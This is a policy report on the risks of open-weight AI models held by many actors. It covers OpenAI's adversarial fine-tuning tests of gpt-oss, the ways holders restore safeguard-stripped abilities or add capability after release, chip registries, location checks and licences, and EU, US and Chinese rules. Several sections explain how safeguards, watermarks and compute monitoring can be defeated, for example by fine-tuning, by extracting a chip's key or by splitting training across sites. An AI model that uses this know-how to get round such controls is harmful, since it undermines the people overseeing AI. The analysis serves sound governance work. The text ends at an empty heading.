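Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the altered model to be below High. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release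 the model.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training. But they may have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss, because they used small training sets and simple software tools.

They also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to existing models. If each of five releases scores 4 points higher than the last, the total rise is 20 points, even if no single step looks important. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well. The findings go out of date quickly. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed an attack on a simulated network.

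Few developers have reported this sort of test. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one with a published test of hostile fine-tuning. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported.

### What holders can add later

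A test before release measures a model with the tools and methods available at the time. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. If a model is 10 points below a danger threshold at release, and new tools add 4 points a year, it will reach the threshold in two and a half years even if nobody changes the weights.

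One source of such gains is extra computing at run time. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by generating many attempts and combining them. At half a byte per weight, that model fits into 2 gigabytes of memory, so someone with an ordinary laptop can get better results by running it for longer. But when Wallace and colleagues had several copies of altered gpt-oss vote on biology questions, the scores did not improve.

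Software around the model can help more. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. Building such a system takes skill, but the design spreads freely once someone publishes it. In the gpt-oss study's hacking tests, most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Better software might fix some of these problems in older models without any new knowledge of hacking.

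Holders can also add private data or equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would. Few holders have anything that valuable, but public bodies might, since they hold confidential records and sometimes classified research. A developer that isn't allowed to see such data can't test its model with it.

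Goemans and colleagues accept that developers should keep testing the base model. They suggest that developers ask what a person with given resources could get from the model within a given time, instead of looking for an absolute maximum. For an open-weight model, that time should arguably cover the years people are likely to keep using it. They also propose monitoring after release, but this would miss use on private machines.

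### Tracing copies and proving origin

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, resistance to tampering, tests of altered models, staged release, and the tracing of models after release. Tracing models and testing thousands of altered versions are the most relevant problems when many actors hold the models.

A model watermark is a pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that identifies where the model came from. Ideally, an investigator could use it to recognise a copy of a published model under another name. But current watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, all of which ordinary holders do routinely. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because they can be useful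 even though people can evade them with some effort.

Investigators can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little compute, but Hugging Face's 2.5 million public models make roughly 3.1 trillion pairs. Even if a test wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a million, comparing every pair would produce about 3 million false matches. Existing methods also work poorly when a model has several parents or its holder tries to hide its ancestry.

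The digital signatures that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise buyers to check can prove the origin of an unaltered file. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the developer's public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

The check also fails after legitimate fine-tuning. The firm that altered the model can sign its own version and name the original, but the signature proves only who signed the file, not how the firm changed it or whether the result is safe. Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to fill this gap, for example by proving that a developer left certain data out of training. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights still takes far too much computation. Anyone who alters a model for criminal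 use can leave it unsigned, so signatures mainly help honest holders avoid bad files.

Staged release lets developers learn how people use a model before they publish all of it. A developer could, for example, put part of the model on users' machines and keep the rest on its own server. The developer then keeps some control for a while, but the model runs more slowly because the two parts must communicate for every token. If the part on the server is small, users may also be able to reconstruct it.

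### Years of attempts

Laboratory tests of tampering last hours or weeks, but someone with a copy of a model can keep it for years and try each new method of attack on it. A failed attack therefore shows only that the methods the researchers tried did not work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could extract more from their models than the ones they tried.

Holders can also share the cost of an attack. If restoring a missing ability costs $50,000 and one group posts the result online, the cost works out to $10 per person when 5,000 people use it. This is the best-shot rule from public goods theory, but here it helps attackers. Tests that measure the cost for one attacker will overestimate how much protection a safeguard gives once attackers share their work.

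The tests may exaggerate the danger posed by ordinary individuals. Few people have OpenAI's training methods or millions of dollars to spend, and a safeguard that takes a few days to remove may deter someone acting on impulse. None of these experiments measured how many people would give up, or whether those who persisted could use the models' answers to cause harm.

Holders can also switch models. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 about a month after GLM-5.2 came out, so a holder frustrated by one model's safeguards may soon find another model without them. In that case, filtering by one developer will have little lasting effect on determined users unless the developers of comparable open models do it too.

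## Feasibility studies of tracking chips and training

A holder who switches to another model still needs chips to run it, and chips cannot be downloaded. Researchers have therefore proposed ways for governments to find out where AI chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. Most of these proposals exist only as designs and cost estimates. Very few have been tested in the field, and even fewer against an opponent trying to defeat them.

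Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades the readiness of 20 measures. A "near-term" measure needs engineering work but no basic research. He based the grades on his own reading of published studies, without independent tests or a survey of experts, and did not examine economic costs in general.

| Measure | Readiness in April 2026 | Published cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
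| Chip registry | Near-term | No figure |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Under $1 million over several years |
| Time-limited operating licence | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, about 4 more to spread |
| Reporting of large clusters and training runs | Usable now | No figure |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperation; near-term against evasion | No figure |
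| Customer checks by cloud providers | Near-term | No figure |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | No figure, but labour-intensive |

### A registry of chips

A registry gives each advanced chip a unique identity at the factory and tracks the chip through every sale until it is destroyed. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way. New chips would be fairly easy to register, because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips (those below 14 nanometres) in 2023.

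Chips already sold are harder to trace. Barnett notes that there may be no formal records of smuggled chips, and that governments may refuse to list chips in military data centres. Governments might also stockpile chips if they expected a ban. Chips give off no radiation, so border officials can't detect them as they might detect uranium. Analysts can already search customs data for suspicious trade routes, but this is more likely to expose a large smuggling network than the resale of a few servers.

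### Location from signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took. The chip can be no farther away than light travels in half the round-trip time. Light covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is no more than 1,500 km away.

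If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is over 2,000 km away. A 30-millisecond reply doesn't, since the chip could be up to 4,500 km away. Signals travel more slowly through cables than light does through empty space, and network equipment adds further delay. An honest owner with a poor connection might therefore be unable to prove where a chip is. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

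Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Companies' own compliance work would presumably cost extra.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the secret key from a chip could fake the chip's location. The location check also doesn't identify who is using the chip or what work it is doing. A chip that never goes online can't respond to the check, so Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified.

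### Licences that expire

A time-limited licence would give a regulator that power. The chip would need a valid permission signed by the regulator, and would slow down or stop when that permission expired. In one RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so 750 unlicensed chips would do the work of seven or eight licensed ones. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock through a similar mechanism.

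The extra circuits take up little space. One design puts 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. The total, 400 million, is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. But Ansari doubts that such small blocks could also resist serious tampering.

Another design puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ansari reported that by April 2026 nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attacks.

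If development had begun in 2026, licensed chips would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Chips without licences would keep working in the meantime. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing might by then be too dispersed for governments to impose the feature. His pessimistic estimate for when this will happen is 2032, and his optimistic estimate is 2036.

The owner also has physical access to the chip and can try to alter it. Ansari argues that even a government couldn't practically alter thousands of chips one by one, so designers should aim to make tampering leave evidence, not to make it impossible. This argument is weaker for small holders. Most of them lack the necessary laboratory, but one with access to it would need to alter only a few chips. Evidence of tampering also helps only if someone inspects the chips.

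### Registering large clusters

A government can also require the owner or host of a large cluster to report it. A 2023 US executive order required this for clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the threshold was about 100,000 of these chips. Another order revoked the requirement in January 2025.

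A US export rule now uses a far lower limit, equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, that many H100s would take just over seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations estimated for Kimi K2.5's training.

The 2023 order showed that reporting is administratively possible. But Ansari points out that governments rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Most fine-tuning also goes unreported because it uses so little compute.

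### Recognising training from outside

Electricity meters can reveal very large training runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest at well over 100 megawatts, about the load of 80,000 households. Smaller runs are much harder to notice. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, which by the same conversion is the load of 120 households. Meters also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

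Adding data on network traffic, memory and processor use makes training easier to recognise. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on disguised work. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose an authority checks 1,000 clusters, of which ten are training models without permission, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of violators and 5% of innocent clusters. It would flag nine or ten violators and about 50 innocent clusters, so roughly five in six alarms would be false.

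Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A model answering questions sends out perhaps a few kilobytes of text at a time. Groups of chips that train a model together must exchange updates about as large as the model itself, which would be 200 gigabytes for 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside, so they can answer users but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. The equipment would need only minor changes, but inspectors would need access to the site. Ansari found no study of which limit would stop advanced training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

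### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. They would not need to look at the customer's data or code. They would also check who the customer is and who ultimately owns the business, as banks do.

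However, each provider sees only its own customers, and someone who owns a cluster has no provider. Customers can also move to countries with weaker rules.

Chip suppliers can put pressure on foreign providers. Under the new US rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter must treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Nvidia has gone further and would refuse to sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

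### Inspectors and informants

If owners let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. But they can't watch thousands of small sites continuously. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible even for large sites.

Interviews could reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts, though this depends on how well people lie. Barnett suggests regular interviews with leading AI researchers, because few people can currently advance the frontier and a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. These interviews would work less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

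Whistleblower schemes are simple and have precedents, but they are weak against projects with few participants, as the earlier formula for detection suggests. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites the sponsor's office as saying that at least eight Chinese networks have had transactions of more than $100 million each. Informing on one of those networks could make someone rich, but informing on a firm with only $200,000 in assets would pay at most $60,000, which may not be enough to justify risking a career.

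### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building constantly exchange results. To spread training over several sites, a developer gives each site a copy of the model and a different part of the training data. Each site adjusts its copy, and the sites periodically combine their adjustments. Newer methods combine them much less often, which can cut communication by a factor of 500. Kryś and colleagues think ordinary internet connections might then be enough.

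Here, "distributed training" means that a single organisation coordinates training across several sites. Large companies do this mainly because it is difficult to get enough electricity in one place, and OpenAI and Google have already used several data centres to train a single model. In "decentralised training", by contrast, a community contributes the computers and no central body coordinates them.

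Decentralised training was still far behind centralised training when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Startups had used chips on different continents to train models with about 10 billion weights, but these performed worse than other models of similar size. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many weights. The scientific project Folding@home pooled about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but its work was very different from AI training.

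A cluster threshold works only if dangerous models need large clusters. Developers can get around a size threshold by splitting work across small sites, though at added cost. The US rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together when they share computing resources or workloads.

Governments could also lower the threshold, but they would then have many more sites to watch. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies. He concedes that skilled opponents might evade the traffic checks.

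Distributed training makes chips usable in more places but doesn't reduce the number needed. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest extending them to memory speed and networking equipment. A fully decentralised project would be harder to shut down, because the other computers could carry on if one dropped out and there would be no operator who could be ordered to stop. No project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

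### Six layers and small holders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which it calls layers. Two record what chips do, one through security features built into the chips and the other through devices that copy the data passing between them. A third compares sensor readings, such as power use, with the work a data centre has declared. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

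Each complete layer is meant to verify compliance on its own. If each missed 40% of violations and the misses were independent, all six would miss 0.4%, and the last three alone would miss 6.4%. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to be easy to circumvent until there is much more research, so for now verification would depend mainly on people.

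They also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, so their cautious optimism does not apply to someone with a single server.

Measures attached to each chip are the most likely to keep working when hardware is scattered. A registry entry or location check can apply to a chip in a garage as well as one in a data centre, provided the chip's key is secure and its owner has to respond. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because many sites can together act as one data centre and hidden sites are hard to find. Barnett considers it much easier to track newly made chips than to find those already sold. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might still expose a group with many members.

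Electricity monitoring, cluster thresholds and routine inspections are much less effective at small sites. Classifiers also become less accurate when training is spread over several cloud providers. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement might have to cover "relatively small data centers", but they mean collections of around 5,000 chips. They would exclude chips not classed as AI chips, which could leave out many gaming cards.

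The larger gap is that most of these measures are meant to detect training, while most holders run or fine-tune existing models. Ansari found almost no work on how to govern inference.

### Losing the option of restraint

Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to halt or slow AI development if they later decided they needed to. He starts from a possible international agreement that would ban training above a certain amount of compute, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that made the ban easier to evade. He lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible to enforce, and judges whether each could be reversed.

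| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Defeat of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training limits | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of models that can run autonomously |
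| Politics | AI company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Several of these developments make others worse. If better algorithms allow a dangerous model to run or train on fewer chips, each untracked chip matters more. Even an unreleased dangerous model may cause lasting trouble, because once it exists, governments would have to monitor inference, including on small clusters. Barnett doubts this would be practical and thinks it would be far cheaper to prevent the training.

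He recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures such as a registry, but a weaker one for expensive measures, because a government that doesn't know the limit can't tell whether it has already been passed.

His proposal to steer small buyers from owning chips to renting them through the cloud would affect these buyers unequally. A university that needs 100 chips for a month might save money by renting, but a hospital might have to send confidential records off site. The policy would also do nothing about chips that small buyers already own.

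### Privacy, cost and competition

Ansari warns that monitoring can expose personal information and commercial secrets, and that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry. Baker and colleagues suggest using technology that keeps the monitored data confidential and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also suggest monitoring only very large projects, a protection that a government would have to give up if it extended the checks to small holders.

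Countries that import chips have a further objection to remote licences. Whoever controls the licences could disable computers in another country's hospitals or banks, and most advanced chips come from companies in the United States and a few allied countries. Researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could refuse a licence, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

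The strongest evidence that controls can backfire commercially comes from satellites. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms-export rules argues that the rules led foreign manufacturers to build and advertise satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States already restricted its best chips in China, so Huawei's sales there are weak evidence of whether buyers elsewhere would reject a chip because it reported its location.

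Ansari cites a game-theory model that supports moderate controls, because very strict ones speed up a rival's own chip development and very lax ones allow persistent evasion. Expensive compliance could also favour the largest companies over universities and small firms. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could counter the resulting concentration and allow models to learn from private data without handing it to a central company.

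### American bills and rules

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location or inventory checks on exported AI chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence act, which still had to pass.

The bill leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March. The committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and inspections or statements from companies could be enough. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections are described only as "periodic", which might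 give owners time to move smuggled chips. The committee's version gave the department a year to impose the requirement.

Industry statements about the feasibility of chip tracking conflict. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

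The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two other bills attached to the defence act, includes provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department wider powers over cloud access, passed the House in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by mid-November. Under the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

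The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted without a new law. Its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued the remote-access rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19 as the rule's effective date. A licence is required when a data centre will provide more than the threshold amount of computing to companies that are based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or that have a parent company there. Existing operators have 90 days to get one.

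The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, and had supported legislation apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. Even if the rule survives, it does not apply to small holders in most countries, because it depends on where a customer is based and covers only large amounts of computing.

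Nvidia may provide the closest thing to a large field trial. Eastland reports that the company will require foreign "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track the chips' location for US government audits. The requirement would not cover a buyer who keeps a few servers for private use.

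## How rules and standards differ between actors

Like the rule on remote access to chips, most laws on AI models apply only above a certain size. To show who falls below it, the table lists the main duties of four actors in early December 2026. They are a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue, a 20-person firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result to law offices, a site that hosts other people's models, and a city that runs a model on its own servers to answer residents' questions and sort benefit claims.

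| Rule and status | Frontier developer | 20-person firm | Hosting site | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model rules in force, most high-risk rules from December 2027 | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; above 10²⁵ FLOP, also testing, incident reports and security | Model duties only if its changes use over a third of the original training compute | No model duties for storing others' files; disclosure duties if it runs a chatbot | Some disclosure duties now; oversight and record-keeping for high-risk uses later |
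| California SB 53: in force | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, public reports and incident reports; with revenue over $500 million, also a safety plan | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act: main duties from January 2027 | Much the same as California | None | None | None |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures: in force | Content, data and registration duties for public services | The same duties if it serves the public | The same duties if it answers the public's requests | None for internal use; duties possible for a public chatbot |
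| China's draft export controls: registration in force, licences proposed | Licence to export the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence if it exports such a model | Licence to run such a model abroad | None for use at home |

General laws on fraud, privacy and negligence still apply to all four.

### The EU's compute tests

The EU's AI Act covers the most actors. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the developer of such a model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the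 training data.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

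Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties, and foreign ones need not appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and some leading open models probably do. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

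De Gregorio's *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) objected that the term "open-source" was ambiguous. A strict reading would require developers to release their training data, which few do, while a loose one could let risky models escape scrutiny. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't list training data among the things a developer must publish, which favours the looser reading. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Act's safety duties suit companies that run their own models, not developers who have published the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty, as Özcan and colleagues note, and stresses safeguards and documentation before release.

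The 20-person firm becomes a provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Running 64 chips for a month, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would use about 1% of that. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set fixed thresholds for firms that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute.

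A firm that passes the test usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. The fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 0.05% of the original training compute, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount that would trigger the EU's one-third test. Removing refusals can take even less compute. The test therefore exempts the most worrying fine-tuning along with the ordinary fine-tuning the Commission meant to exempt.

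The rules that apply to the city depend on how it uses the model. Sorting benefit claims is a high-risk use, so the city will need human oversight, logs and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements just before they were due to apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new start date as December 2, 2027. A city that builds its own benefits system from a downloaded model could also count as the system's provider and take on duties that a vendor would otherwise have.

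Other EU rules apply whatever the actor's size. Since August 2, 2026, operators have generally had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, urges the federation's members to check this and other transparency duties. On December 2, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A hosting site that only stores model files has few duties under the AI Act, but the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires it to act on notices of illegal content.

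### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. They must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A 20-person firm that modifies another developer's model stays outside the law, even if that model is well above the threshold, because the original developer's compute doesn't count toward the firm's total.

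New York amended its RAISE Act to use much the same thresholds as California's SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 bars California's cities from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though a city can still decide how its own staff use AI.

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 20, 2026 had reached 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimates. The strongest open-weight models at the time were Chinese, so the models the firm and the city would most want to download were probably below the American thresholds.

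China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services open to the public in mainland China. A 20-person firm with a public chatbot has the same basic duties as Alibaba. Both must keep out prohibited content, respect personal data and intellectual property, and undergo a security assessment if their service could sway public opinion. An organisation that uses a model only internally is exempt. Özcan and colleagues point out that the measures focus less on the particular risks of advanced AI, such as unexpected abilities. The measures therefore cover small public services that American laws do not cover, but mostly for reasons other than preventing catastrophic misuse.

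### Why laws spare small actors

Compliance has fixed costs. If documentation and legal advice cost $200,000 a year, they take 5% of revenue from a firm with $4 million in sales and 0.04% from one with $500 million. The smallest banks in the GAO study had a similar disadvantage. Heavy rules could therefore leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. De Gregorio adds that laws requiring developers to control the use of their models implicitly favour closed models, because developers of open models cannot control how people use them.

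*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a more practical reason. The state can easily observe a few frontier firms, but it has trouble seeing what small actors do. New capabilities also usually appear at the frontier first, so supervising it shows governments what many others will soon have. Ball doubts that any regime covering everyone is currently possible.

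Small risks add up across many independent firms. A regulator looking at the firms one at a time could still reasonably exempt every one, because each has few customers and modest computing power and so seems to pose little risk.

The gap widens as the compute needed for a given capability falls. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training Grok 4 took five times the compute set by California's threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher, took 6% of that threshold and 58% of the EU's. At the general rates of progress given earlier, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in seven months to a little over two years.

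A fixed threshold may also cover too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, even if their models are well behind the frontier and they can't easily comply with the law. Raising the threshold would spare them but miss more models with dangerous capabilities, while lowering it to follow a particular capability would bring in ever more small actors. Ball therefore prefers to regulate frontier companies as a whole, including all their models and internal practices. This approach suits companies that update their models almost weekly, but by design it leaves out everyone else.

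### Attempts to override state law

The American exemptions may change, because the federal government has spent over a year trying to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order used federal money to discourage states from setting standards, whereas in 1903 the federal government had used it to get state militias to meet a national standard.

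None of this was a statute overriding state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no such power. By then, Colorado had replaced its 2024 AI act with a lighter law based on notices, before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

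A proposal in Congress is narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate people who deploy or use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

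In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which improved the stricter version's prospects.

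The industry argues for one national rule on the basis of cost. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025, and estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on December 1 that conflicting state rules could burden small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and wants states free to respond to new risks.

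For small holders, who regulates use matters more. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and the states to govern AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work similarly, leaving the 20-person firm and the city mainly to the states, most of which have no rules aimed at dangerous capabilities held by such actors.

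### Right-to-compute laws and city purchasing

Some state laws protect small holders from regulation. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, the state may restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule against using AI to attack a hospital would easily meet this test, but a state registry of every powerful graphics card might not, since most owners would be gamers. The law does not bind the federal government, so it cannot block national export controls or chip tracking.

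Cities can set rules for AI suppliers through their purchasing contracts. Amsterdam drew up standard contract clauses that require suppliers of algorithms to explain how their products work and allow audits. In the United States, San José started the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share policies and contract templates. Vendors fill in one of these templates to describe a system's training data and performance. A small city can copy these documents without employing its own AI specialists.

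Setting rules through procurement contracts works when a vendor wants the contract. A city that downloads a free model has no vendor to sign one, and the developer may be abroad and unaware that the city uses its model. The city's staff then have to do the testing that a contract would have required of the vendor. The city also has to supervise itself, unless a higher level of government attaches conditions to its grants.

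### Ratings, hosting terms and voluntary promises

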